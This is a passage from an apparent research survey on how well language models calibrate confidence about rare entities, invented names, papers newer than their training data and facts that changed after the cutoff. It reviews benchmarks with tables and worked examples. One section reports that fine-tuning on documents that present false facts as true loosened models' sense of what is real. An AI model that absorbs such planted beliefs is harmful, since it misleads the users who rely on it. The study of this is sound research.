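These results come from one family of models. Some of the entities that seem to appear only once probably also appear under another name. Ye and colleagues also did not match the two groups for difficulty, which may explain some of the overconfidence.

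Confidence stated as a number may respond even less to rarity. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* groups users by the popularity of an item they had actually chosen, which was withheld from the model. On the toy catalogue, 52% of the items Mistral Large recommended to the popular-item group existed, against 28% for the obscure-item group. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share fell from 50% to 40%. Average confidence hardly changed, so ECE rose from 0.34 to 0.59 for Mistral and from 0.24 to 0.35 for Claude. On a catalogue of local businesses, the differences were much smaller, and one of the four models was slightly better calibrated for the obscure-item group. The models may also have taken the request for confidence as a request to rate the quality of each recommendation, in which case flat ratings would not show a failure to judge whether the item exists.

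### What confidence follows instead

Ni and colleagues studied what affects confidence in six models from 2023 and 2024. They asked the models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born, and measured confidence as the average token probability of the answer. With the other measures held fixed, the popularity of the question's subject correlated only weakly with confidence (0.04 to 0.26). For films and songs, confidence correlated more strongly with how often Wikipedia mentions the subject together with the model's answer (0.17 to 0.61).

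This held for wrong answers too, although the strength of the relationship varied a lot between models. A model might name a film's producer as its director and be confident because the film and the producer are often mentioned together. For birthplaces, joint mentions of a player and a city were scarce and had almost no relation to confidence. GPT-3.5 instead drew on a small set of well-known cities. The median wrong city had 186 sitelinks, compared with 75 for the median true birthplace on those questions.

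Ni and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether a model's answer was right. With the model's confidence as its only input, the network had an AUROC of 0.84 and an ECE of 0.05. Adding the joint-mention count raised the AUROC to 0.88 and left the ECE almost unchanged. The count therefore added information that the confidence lacked, which suggests that the confidence did not fully account for rarity. Part of the gain probably comes from a kind of fact-checking, though, since a song's page usually names its performer.

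Adding the popularity of the question's subject instead raised the share of answers that the network correctly classified as right or wrong only from 77.1% to 77.9%. The token probabilities may therefore already contain most of the information that popularity provides about accuracy, even though they are far too high overall. Before any correction, average confidence in wrong answers was 0.77.

Abdallah and colleagues reported a much more striking result, but it depends on the design of their test. They gave 22 open models multiple-choice questions and grouped the answers by the popularity of the option the model chose. Average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 in every group, but accuracy fell from 45% for little-known options to 3% for famous ones. In several versions of the test, they had deliberately made some or all of the wrong options more famous than the right one. Choosing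 a famous option was then nearly certain to be a mistake, and the models had no information indicating this.

Their comparison of different wrong options for the same question is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 58.7% right when the wrong options were more famous than the right answer and 67.3% when they were less famous. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55.4% and 64.6%. Llama 3 8B showed no such effect, at 45.5% and 44.9%. Some capable models do seem more likely to err when the wrong options are more famous, but the test recorded only the closed models' choices, so it can't show whether they were also more confident in the famous wrong answers.

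### Local facts and the choice of confidence measure

A fact can also be sparsely documented because nearly all the text about it is in one language. In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,064 questions in eleven languages about local history, customs, beliefs and expressions. Native speakers wrote the questions from local sources. A search found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions.

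Most of the models tested for calibration were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated confidence above 90%. Expected calibration error was 0.34 for GPT-5.2, 0.39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.59 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.68 for Qwen3-Next. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the 21 models in the main test, so broad knowledge did not guarantee good calibration. The study has no matching set of well-documented facts, so it shows severe overconfidence on local questions but not how much worse it is than on well-documented ones.

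Stated confidence may be an especially poor guide on questions about rare entities. On PopQA, *Calibration Is Not Enough* found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, had an ECE of 0.71 for stated confidence, worse than that of ordinary instruction-following models. The likelihood the reasoning models assigned to the answer's text had an ECE of only 0.30. It also separated right from wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.68 for stated confidence. These models' probabilities therefore contained a good deal of usable information that their stated confidence did not reflect.

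### How selecting hard questions distorts calibration

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with undisputed answers, is a common test of obscure knowledge. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They had people write questions and allowed them to keep only those that at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, answered incorrectly.

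Wei and colleagues compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy. All the models tested this way were overconfident, though larger models were less so than smaller ones. They also asked each question 100 times and compared how often a model gave its most common answer with how often that answer was correct. For o1-preview, the two rates were about equal, so it was close to calibrated by this measure.

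Discarding questions that a model answers correctly can make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose models A and B each give 80% confidence on 1,000 questions, and each gets 800 right. A tester then keeps only the 200 questions that A got wrong. B lacks some of the same knowledge as A and gets 100 of these right, so its accuracy on them is 50%, while its confidence is still 80%.

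| Questions | A: accuracy | A: ECE | B: accuracy | B: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 80% | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| The 200 that A got wrong | 0% | 0.80 | 50% | 0.30 |

The selection makes A look very inaccurate and B look badly overconfident, although neither model has changed. If B's errors had been independent of A's, B would have got 160 of the 200 right and its ECE would still be zero. The distortion is therefore worst for the model used in the selection and for others that make similar mistakes, such as later versions from the same developer. SimpleQA's rule is milder than the one in this example, because it kept a question if at least one of four answers was wrong.

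Wei and colleagues point out that Anthropic's Claude models also scored poorly on SimpleQA, so the questions were not hard only for GPT-4. This doesn't rule out an effect of the question selection on measured calibration, since the two developers' models may well have gaps in common. However, Nakkiran and colleagues found open base models well calibrated on SimpleQA when they measured confidence by agreement among samples, so the selection does not make every model look overconfident.

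For *SimpleQA Verified*, a 1,000-question version of SimpleQA, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) removed wrong labels and repetition (119 of the original questions were about when a Colombian municipality was founded). They also selected for difficulty. Where several questions shared a source, for example, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. In the last step they dropped 73 questions that leading models all answered correctly, which alone lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 58.4 to 55.6. Using models from three developers spreads the distortion more evenly but doesn't remove it. The standard score also uses only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so measuring calibration requires collecting confidence separately.

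Such filtering is widespread. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a similar filter for its questions on factual recall. Chen and colleagues encouraged their question writers to try questions on commercial models first, and then reviewed those that GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 or Doubao usually answered correctly. The calibration errors they report are probably too high as a result, although GPT-5.2, which is closely related to GPT-5, was the best calibrated model they name. The comparison by Ye and colleagues deserves more weight here because they chose entities by their frequency in the training data, not by whether a model got them wrong.

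### Having an uncertainty signal and acting on it

A model may register that a name is unfamiliar and still answer as if it were not. Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026), in *TailNLG*, measured the registering part in six open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They sorted Wikidata entities by the number of recorded claims and computed the perplexity of each name:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

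Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the name and $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to token $t$. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to pick each token from 50 equally likely ones. Rare entities had higher perplexity than common ones. The same was almost always true even when the prompt gave the models database facts about the entities to turn into sentences.

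So rarity does affect a model's probabilities, but the effect is an imperfect guide to what the model doesn't know. An unusual spelling raises perplexity, and an obscure person's name may have low perplexity because the name is common. The probability of a name is also different from the model's confidence in a particular answer. A model could assign a very low probability to a village's name and then assign 95% to a wrong guess about which country the village is in.

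Models differ widely in whether they act on their uncertainty. For *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) drew random entities from Wikidata and asked 25 models to describe each one and give three facts about it. An automatic check first sorted the replies into descriptions that fitted the entity, descriptions that did not, and abstentions. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave a fitting description 38.8% of the time, but Llama abstained on 31% of the questions and described the wrong thing on 30%, while Gemma abstained on under 3% and described the wrong thing on 59%. Robertson and colleagues treat the two models as having equally broad knowledge, though Llama may have known a little more, since it might have been able to describe some of the entities it declined.

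A high abstention rate does not show that a model abstains on the right questions. OpenAI's small open model GPT-oss-20B abstained on 56% of questions, yet half of its remaining replies did not fit the entity. GPT-5 mini abstained on 50%, and only 8% of its remaining replies did not fit the entity. GPT-5 mini probably also knew more, so the difference isn't purely due to better judgement about when to abstain.

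Two versions of Claude in the results of Chen and colleagues allow a closer look at what extra abstention achieves.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 34.1% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 21.7% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 43.2% | 1.7% |

From the older version of Claude to the newer one, abstentions rose by 21 points, wrong answers fell by 12.4 and right answers fell by 8.6. If both versions know about the same amount, around 41% of the answers the newer one withheld would have been right, compared with 59% of all the answers the older one attempted. The newer version therefore abstained on questions it was more likely than average to get wrong, but it also lost many correct answers. GPT-5.5 gave more right answers and more wrong answers than either version, and the table doesn't show whether it failed to detect its uncertainty or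 answered despite it.

The same problem affects the "hallucination rate" on AA-Omniscience, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get fully right. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, published very different rates for leading models in late 2026. In October it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

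These figures show that the two Gemini models rarely give a wrong answer instead of abstaining when they lack a correct one, which matters to anyone who can't check the replies. They don't show which model is best calibrated, because the test doesn't record the models' confidence. The rate also leaves out correct answers, so it doesn't measure how likely a model's answers are to be correct. For example, a model that answered 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and 59 incorrectly, and abstained on 41, would have a rate of 59%, and 94% of its answers would be correct. A model with 100 correct answers, 531 wrong ones and 369 abstentions would have the same rate, but only 16% of its answers would be correct.

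## Tests on invented entities and entities newer than the training data

A tester can seldom be sure that a model never saw a real fact, even a rare one, but can be sure with invented entities. If a tester makes up a river, no model can have learned where it starts, so every specific answer is wrong and the tester needs no answer key.

A real entity newer than the training data looks the same to a model as an invented one. Neither a company founded last month nor one that a tester made up this morning appears in the training data, but only the first exists. A model that treats every unfamiliar name as fake will do very well on tests with invented names, but it will also tell users that real companies, papers and events do not exist.

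### Names that refer to nothing

Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 non-existent names for *PHANTOMBENCH* by recombining parts of real ones. They made technical terms by splicing words together and putting the results into existing phrases. For example, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". They made entity names by attaching a distinctive word or phrase to a common pattern, such as a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human" and a "Battle for Wagner". They then searched for each name in Dolma, a public collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text, and discarded any name that appeared there.

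The check could miss a real entity, because Dolma's text ends in 2023 and an exact search doesn't find other wordings. Some of the names also have an obvious literal meaning. For example, anyone who knows that levamisole is a drug would take "levamisole dermatitis" to mean a skin inflammation that it causes. A model can still pass by presenting such a reading as a guess, because a reply fails only if it treats the name as real without expressing enough uncertainty. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the replies, and on a sample of 120 it agreed with human annotators at least as well as they agreed with one another.

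Jung and Gonen tested 21 models, including six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters that they tested on the full set. On average, these six failed on 16.2% of questions about whether the thing exists, 22% of questions about its date, 29% about its place and 33.4% about its meaning. Averaged over all four types, failure rates ran from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The next table gives results for some of the models on smaller samples of the names.

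| Model | Terms: "does it exist?" | Terms: meaning | Entities: "does it exist?" | Entities: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 7% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 48% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low effort) | 4% | 55% | 5% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 9% | 67% | 15% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 33% | 22% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 29% | 29% |

The question "What does X mean?" presupposes, or takes for granted, that X means something, and models often accept that assumption. The same model may deny that a term exists when asked directly, then define it when asked what it means. Presupposition can't fully explain the failures, because "When was X first introduced?" presupposes just as much, yet the six models failed on fewer questions about dates than about meaning. Llama 3.1 8B even failed less often on dates (1.4%) than on existence (10.0%).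 Jung and Gonen suggest that models can fabricate an answer more easily when a question has a wider range of plausible answers.

The strongest models tested were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, both from 2025. Pro recognised almost all the invented terms as invented when asked directly, but accepted 29% of the invented entities. Human raters found these entities less specific than rare real ones (2.6 against 3.6 on a five-point scale), so models may have associated a vague name such as "Delta Air train crash" with a real event.

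The reasoning models failed on more than half of the questions about meaning. Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models are more prone to fabricate, but they didn't compare any of them with a non-reasoning version of the same model. More reasoning seemed to help GPT-OSS, whose failure rate on questions about where a term came from fell from 73% at low effort to 44% at medium effort. However, the 44% counts only the quarter of its medium-effort replies to these questions that finished within the length limit.

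Larger models were not reliably better either. In the Qwen 3 family, the failure rate on questions about an invented entity's place fell from 33% for the smallest model to 16% for the 14-billion-parameter model, then rose to 43% for the 32-billion one. Specialist training gave mixed results. MedGemma, a medical model, failed on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for a general model of the same family and size. SaulLM, a legal model, failed on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for its general counterpart.

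Some of the best scores come from abstaining more often in general. The three core models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on common real ones. This effect can be large. In *HalluLens* (2025), an earlier test of 13 models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B accepted 7% of invented names but declined 57% of answerable questions written from Wikipedia pages. GPT-4o accepted 42% of the invented names and declined 4% of the answerable questions.

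Jung and Gonen also propose using invented concepts as a stand-in for rare ones, which are harder to collect. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with those on rare real concepts, but only at 0.322 with those on common ones. Invented names may therefore be an easy way to find out which models will make up answers about obscure subjects. They can't show whether a model is calibrated on those subjects, because rare concepts have right answers that the model may know. And if a model does treat rare and invented names alike, it is failing to tell real things from fake ones, and a test with only invented names can't detect that failure.

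### Probabilities for unfamiliar names

Most of these tests record only whether a model answers as if it knew the entity. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was an early exception. It used a benchmark called UnknownBench to collect models' stated confidence, from 0 to 10, on ordinary questions and on questions with invented concepts or false premises. GPT-4, the best model at the time, refused 65% of the unanswerable questions and 12% of the answerable ones. Leading commercial models refused more often when their stated confidence was low, while many open models barely showed this pattern. On the unanswerable questions, this comparison tests whether a model's stated confidence is consistent with its refusals, not whether that confidence is calibrated.

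Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, read a probability of existence more directly. They asked whether a named thing is real or fictional, began the model's answer with "It is", and compared the probabilities of the next word:

$$p(\text{exists}) = \frac{P(\text{“real”})}{P(\text{“real”}) + P(\text{“fictional”})}$$

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) applied this measure to Qwen3-8B with 24 invented names, each paired with a real thing of the same type (for example, the Ondari River with the Irrawaddy). The average probability was 0.946 for the real things and 0.008 for the invented ones.

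That is excellent discrimination, but the real things were mostly well known, including Trondheim and Rolls-Royce. A model could get the same result by checking only whether a name is familiar. Researchers have found features inside models that respond to familiar names, which would not separate a new company from an invented one. If Qwen3-8B also gives real things newer than its training data a 0.008 probability of existing, its estimates for them are far too low.

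Later training can easily change these probabilities. When Sutradhar and Roger trained copies of the model on documents that presented a single false fact as true, the average probability for unrelated invented names rose from 0.008 to 0.343. Nutter and colleagues found the same effect in larger models and named it "reality drift". In Qwen3-14B, the gap between real and invented names shrank from 87 percentage points to 31. The near-zero probabilities therefore seem to reflect a general tendency to assign low probabilities to unfamiliar names, which training on confident text about other unfamiliar things can weaken.

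A model that doubts whether a thing exists may also still be confident about its details. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compared a model's predictions for the heights of the real Mount Cook and the invented Mount Silverhorn. Entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens, was 2.14 for the real mountain and 2.36 for the invented one, so the model was about as sure of a height in both cases. This is only one pair of names, but it shows why tests should measure confidence in the details as well as in existence.

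Recent models do much better when it is obvious from the question that they lack the information to answer it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 leading models 50 multiple-choice questions about real but inaccessible details, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The better models stated 25% confidence, the chance level with four options, and were right more often than that. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by far the worst calibrated model overall, was slightly underconfident on these questions. A question about an invented but plausible-sounding conference lacks this cue, and a model that treats the conference as real has no obvious reason to lower its confidence.

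In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Gemma 3 4B declined to answer 0.4% of questions about events before its measured cutoff and 12.6% of questions about later events. Gemma 3 27B declined 46.1% of the later ones. Both models evidently detected gaps in their knowledge, but the smaller one still answered most of the later questions.

### Real papers mistaken for fabrications

Models make the opposite error, flagging real papers as fake, when the task is to catch fakes. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gave models bibliographic records, some of real papers and others invented or altered, and asked whether each was valid, hallucinated or uncertain. It measured the false-positive rate, which is the share of real papers that a model flags as hallucinated, leaving out those on which it abstains. The measurements covered papers from 2021 to 2023 and 300 papers from 2024 and 2025.

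| Model | Training cutoff | False positives, 2021–2023 papers | False positives, 2024–2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | August 2024 or earlier | 14.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | June 2025 | 53.3% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 22.8% | 41.3% |
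| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 or earlier | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | October 2025 or earlier | 7.2% | 7.3% |

Eight of the twelve models wrongly flagged 59% to 89% of the recent papers as fake. Most of these models also caught more of the fakes among the recent records, but only because they flagged nearly everything. Kim and colleagues consider it realistic that 2% of the references in a batch of submissions are fabricated. At that rate, only about one in 40 of GPT-5.1's flags on recent papers would be correct.

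The two date ranges only roughly separate papers before and after each model's cutoff. For the two Claude models, most of the recent papers probably came out before training ended, so their steady rates are weak evidence of how they handle papers that are new to them. Kim and colleagues tested this by giving the models only a title and year and asking who wrote the paper. Opus 4.7 could name the authors for 29% of 150 recent papers, but it accepted 84% of the papers it could not recall. Sonnet 4.6 accepted 50% of those it could not recall, and GPT-5.1, which recalled none, accepted 8%.

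Kim and colleagues interpret Opus's result as calibration. A high acceptance rate isn't evidence of calibration in the sense used here, since a model could get one by accepting every record that looks normal. Opus did more than that, because it also caught 72% of the fake recent records. GPT-5.1 caught 96% of them but wrongly flagged ten times as many real papers as Opus did.

A later cutoff seems to help. GPT-5.4's training data ends eleven months after GPT-5.1's. Its false-positive rate was 28% on papers from 2024, against 56% for GPT-5.1, and 57% on papers from 2025, against 99%. The models differ in other ways, so the cutoff may not explain the whole improvement. GPT-5.4's 28% rate is still high for papers that all appeared at least eight months before its cutoff, which suggests that a model can fail to recognise a paper old enough to be in its training data.

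Some of the false positives occur because the model rejects the date. On a set of recent biomedical papers, 89% of the false positives came with an explanation that the date was in the future or beyond the model's training, compared with 2% on older biomedical papers. These models apparently treated the end of their training data as the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) suggests that models may not have a firm representation of the present. In one of its tests, models mostly used the past tense for dated events, with no clear rise in the present or future tense for events near the end of their training data.

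The exact rates depend heavily on the prompt. On 150 older records, a shorter version of the instructions cut GPT-5.1's false-positive rate from 58% to 21%, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. The service behind a model's name can also change. With the same prompt and settings, Opus 4.7's rate on the older papers was 7.2% in May 2026 and 15.4% in September.

Kim and colleagues also reminded each model that its training data has a cutoff and told it to answer "uncertain" if the paper might be newer or it could not confidently recall the paper. The reminder did not include the cutoff date, so the models had to infer which papers it applied to. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate on recent papers fell from 76% to zero, but it abstained on 94% of the recent records and 53% of the older ones. Qwen3-235B abstained on nearly everything. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed little and still flagged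 47% of the recent papers it gave a verdict on. Only Sonnet 4.6 was selective, abstaining on 49% of the recent records and 9% of the older ones while its false-positive rate fell from 19% to 10%.

### Why one threshold cannot fix both errors

Suppose users ask about 100 real things newer than a model's training data and 100 invented ones. The model can use only the familiarity of each name, which is distributed identically in the two groups. It answers that a thing exists if its name's familiarity is above some threshold.

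| Share of names accepted | Invented things accepted | Real things rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 10% | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Letting the model abstain would reduce both, but it would leave more questions unanswered, much as GPT-5.1 did after the reminder.

In this example, the calibrated probability that a given thing exists is 50%, because half of them do. If users asked about 180 new things and 20 invented ones, it would be 90%. A model that gave 90% would be perfectly calibrated for those users, but would have an ECE of 0.90 on a test containing only invented names. So neither a test like PhantomBench nor a set of new entities can by itself measure how well calibrated a model is about whether things exist. A test needs both kinds of name, in a realistic proportion.

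To reduce both errors without abstaining more, the model needs information that differs between the groups. Suppose 80 of the 100 real entities come with a date after the model's cutoff, but only 20 of the invented ones do. Accepting only the entities with such a date gives 20 errors of each kind, or 40 in total instead of 100. If the model instead treats such a date as a sign that an entity is invented and accepts only the others, it makes 160 errors. Knowing today's date is therefore useful, and it also helps the model catch records whose dates really are in the future.

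A model that can look things up still has to interpret a failed search correctly. Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helps commercial chatbots abstain on invented names, probably because it finds no match. Kim and colleagues found that a missing match can also mislead models. With up to five database lookups per record, GPT-5.1 caught 97% of the fakes in the main set instead of 84%, but its false-positive rate rose from 41% to 48%. Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate rose from 13% to 43% when it had access to a reference-checking program. The models tended to flag a paper as soon as one database had no record of it, although each database covers only part of the literature and some take weeks or months to add new preprints.

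Checking in two stages worked much better. The reference-checking program examined every record first, and only those it could not settle went to Sonnet 4.6. Together they caught 99% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real papers. Kim and colleagues treat these results as an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the benchmark. Nearly all the real papers in that test were also from 2021 to 2023, so the databases had had years to add them.

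## Tests on facts that changed after the training cutoff

Stale recall is when a model gives an answer that was correct when its training data ended but is now out of date, such as the name of a country's previous prime minister. This differs from confabulation, where the answer was never correct.

Giving the old name can be reasonable, because a model without access to news can't detect whether a particular post has a new holder. The name in its training data may still be the most likely answer, but the model's confidence in it should fall as time passes.

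### How fast confidence should fall

Suppose a post changes hands at a constant rate of once every two years. The chance that the remembered holder is still in place $t$ years after the training data ended is

$$P(\text{still right}) = e^{-t/2},$$

which is 0.61 after one year and 0.37 after two. For a post that changes hands once every ten years, the figures are 0.90 and 0.82.

This calculation assumes that the model assigned a probability of 100% to the correct holder at the training cutoff. If it assigned 90%, the first figure drops from 0.61 to 0.55. The calculation also assumes that former holders don't return and that a change is equally likely at any time. That last assumption is wrong for offices with fixed terms, where a president is much less likely to be replaced in the first year after an election than in the fifth.

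The model also needs today's date and its own training cutoff date. A model that answers as if no time has passed since the cutoff will give nearly 100% to the holder named in its training data, and after a year it will be overconfident by 39 percentage points. Without the current date, a model can average the probability over the dates on which people are likely to use it. If use is spread evenly from six months to two and a half years after the cutoff, the average is 49%. A model that always gave 49% would be calibrated over the whole period, but underconfident at the start, when the right figure is 78%, and overconfident at the end, when it is 29%.

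Even a model that does all this correctly can appear poorly calibrated on a small test. One election can replace a whole cabinet, and if many of the questions are about that cabinet, the model will get nearly all of them wrong at once.

### Early tests

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, called this problem "poor temporal calibration". They noted that Alaska will probably have the same capital in twenty years, but that its governor then is almost impossible to predict. They built TempLAMA, a set of 50,310 fill-in-the-blank questions with dated answers, such as which team a footballer plays for in a given year. They then trained small models on news from 2010 to 2018, and for one of them they attached the year to each text.

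One test of confidence beyond the training data took facts that a model had answered correctly for 2018 and asked about each year from 2019 to 2029. For every model, the probability of the 2018 answer fell as the year got later. In the model trained with dates, it fell faster for facts with several answers between 2010 and 2020 than for facts with only one. In a second test, with 86 handwritten questions, a baseline model was equally certain about every year, while the models trained on news became less certain about later years, especially for things that change often.

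These tests could show only that confidence moved in the right direction. In 2021 nobody knew the answers for most of those years, so Dhingra and colleagues couldn't check whether a given probability was too high. TempLAMA is also biased towards long-lasting facts. According to *Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models* (2023), the right answer to 71% of its questions is the subject's most frequent answer, so a model can do well while ignoring the year. Later models take some account of dates. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) compared the probabilities that 18 models gave a fact under right and wrong dates. The five best models gave the fact a higher probability under the right date 72% to 83% of the time.

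*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, which grades a model's answers rather than its probabilities. Its 600 questions fall into four groups: facts that never change, facts that change over several years, facts that change within about a year, and questions with a false premise. GPT-4 never got more than 15% of the fast-changing questions right. It declined to answer 60% of them, while ChatGPT declined 16%.

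Vu and colleagues' scoring gives no credit for sensible uncertainty, because it accepts only confident, definitive answers. Their stricter standard accepted a warning that the information might be out of date only if the fact had clearly not changed. A model that named the officeholder it knew from training and added "61% likely to still be right" would therefore fail whenever the post had changed hands, however good its estimate.

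### Recent tests seldom ask for a probability

Studies of confidence often leave out facts that change. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) excludes claims whose truth changes over time, and *Shared Doubt* (2026) filters out time-sensitive questions because the answer key may be out of date. This precaution is sensible, but it removes the questions on which theory predicts the worst overconfidence.

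Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct test in *The Geometry of Forgetting*. They asked six open models about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners, and stated the year in each question. The models' output was no less certain when the fact had changed since training. Several measures, including the entropy of the output, separated changed from unchanged facts with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. A signal inside the same models did much better.

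A perfectly calibrated model would also score 0.5 if every post changed holders at the same rate. But football coaches presumably change more often than company owners, and a model that had learned this should have done somewhat better than chance. The test also doesn't compare confidence with accuracy, so it doesn't measure how overconfident the models were.

### Knowing the date and using it

A model needs to know today's date to make the turnover calculation, but the newest evidence shows that knowing the date is not enough. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) studied a reform that cut Vietnam's 63 provinces to 34 on 1 July 2025. They tested 67 models, including some of the latest, and found that at least 20 knew of the reform, in that they could usually name the new province when the question mentioned the reorganisation.

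Most of these models had learned about the change but didn't apply it by default. When Phan and Nguyen asked which province an old address is in, without giving a date, 14 of the 20 models gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. Starting the question with "as of" and a recent month raised this to 100% for six of the models. Putting the same date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, helped much less. In a follow-up test with reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. With reasoning switched on and the date in the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

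Without prompting, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 gave only the new province about half the time, while the seven earlier Claude models that had learned about the reform did so at most 10% of the time. Claude Fable 5.1 usually gave the old province and then mentioned the change. The main score counts this as a failure, although the user still finds out about the change.

These 20 models had the new answer in their training data, so for them the reform is not a change after the cutoff. The test is still relevant because a model that answers from the old map even when it has learned the new one is unlikely to lower its confidence in the old map to allow for changes it has never seen. The reform also shows that turnover rates can't predict some changes. Provinces rarely merge, but 52 of them did so on the same day. Seven small models that had not learned of the reform gave outdated answers to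 about half of the full set of questions, and lowering their confidence based on past rates would not have helped.

Asking a model to judge an answer may not reveal the problem either. In one experiment, *The Future of Facts* (2026) replaced an invented fact with a new version throughout the training data. The models then produced only the new answer, but they confirmed both the old and new answers when asked to verify them. A tester using P(True) on such a model could get high confidence for two contradictory answers.

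### Stated and effective cutoffs

A model also has to know when its knowledge ends, and the cutoff its developer states is a poor guide to this. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages and checked which version each model predicted best. They called the date of that version the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. (In the rest of this section, the term means the date after which a model's measured knowledge falls to about chance.)

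The RedPajama models had a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 in their training data, but they best predicted the pages as they stood in mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in the data came from versions before 2023. Cheng and colleagues found two causes. Web crawls contain many old copies of pages, even when the crawl itself is recent, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly. Old answers can therefore outnumber new ones even for facts that changed well before the stated cutoff.

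*LLMLagBench* tests later models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. An algorithm looks for dates at which a model's scores drop abruptly. The next table compares these dates with the cutoff the developer states and the one the model gives when asked.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own reply | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
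| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

Calibration depends heavily on which cutoff date is used. If someone asks GPT-OSS-120B in July 2025 who holds the post that changes hands every two years, the holder it remembers has a 61% chance of being right counting from the stated cutoff, 40% from the measured cutoff, and 15% from the date the model gives as its cutoff.

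A drop in score can come from more refusals rather than lost knowledge, because the prompt told models to write "I don't know" when they didn't know. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 (out of 2) in February 2023, while the share of questions it declined rose from 29% to 47%. If each refusal scored zero, its average on the questions it answered was 1.75 both before and after, so its answers did not get worse and it seems to have declined the right questions. By contrast, GPT-OSS-120B still answered 68% of the questions after its measured cutoff, and averaged only about 0.3 on those answers.

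A model's knowledge does not always end abruptly at its training cutoff. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), accuracy on medical guidelines declined gradually, with no sharp drop at the cutoff, whereas *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that errors on forecasting questions jump at each model's own cutoff. Models can also miss recent facts because those facts are obscure. A model in *In-Cell Learning* (2026) scored 0 out of 324 on drug approvals from 2024 to 2026 and 53% on household drugs such as Tylenol, but the new drugs are also far less famous. The paper concludes only that the facts are absent from the model.

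### FinDendro: what models know and what they claim to know

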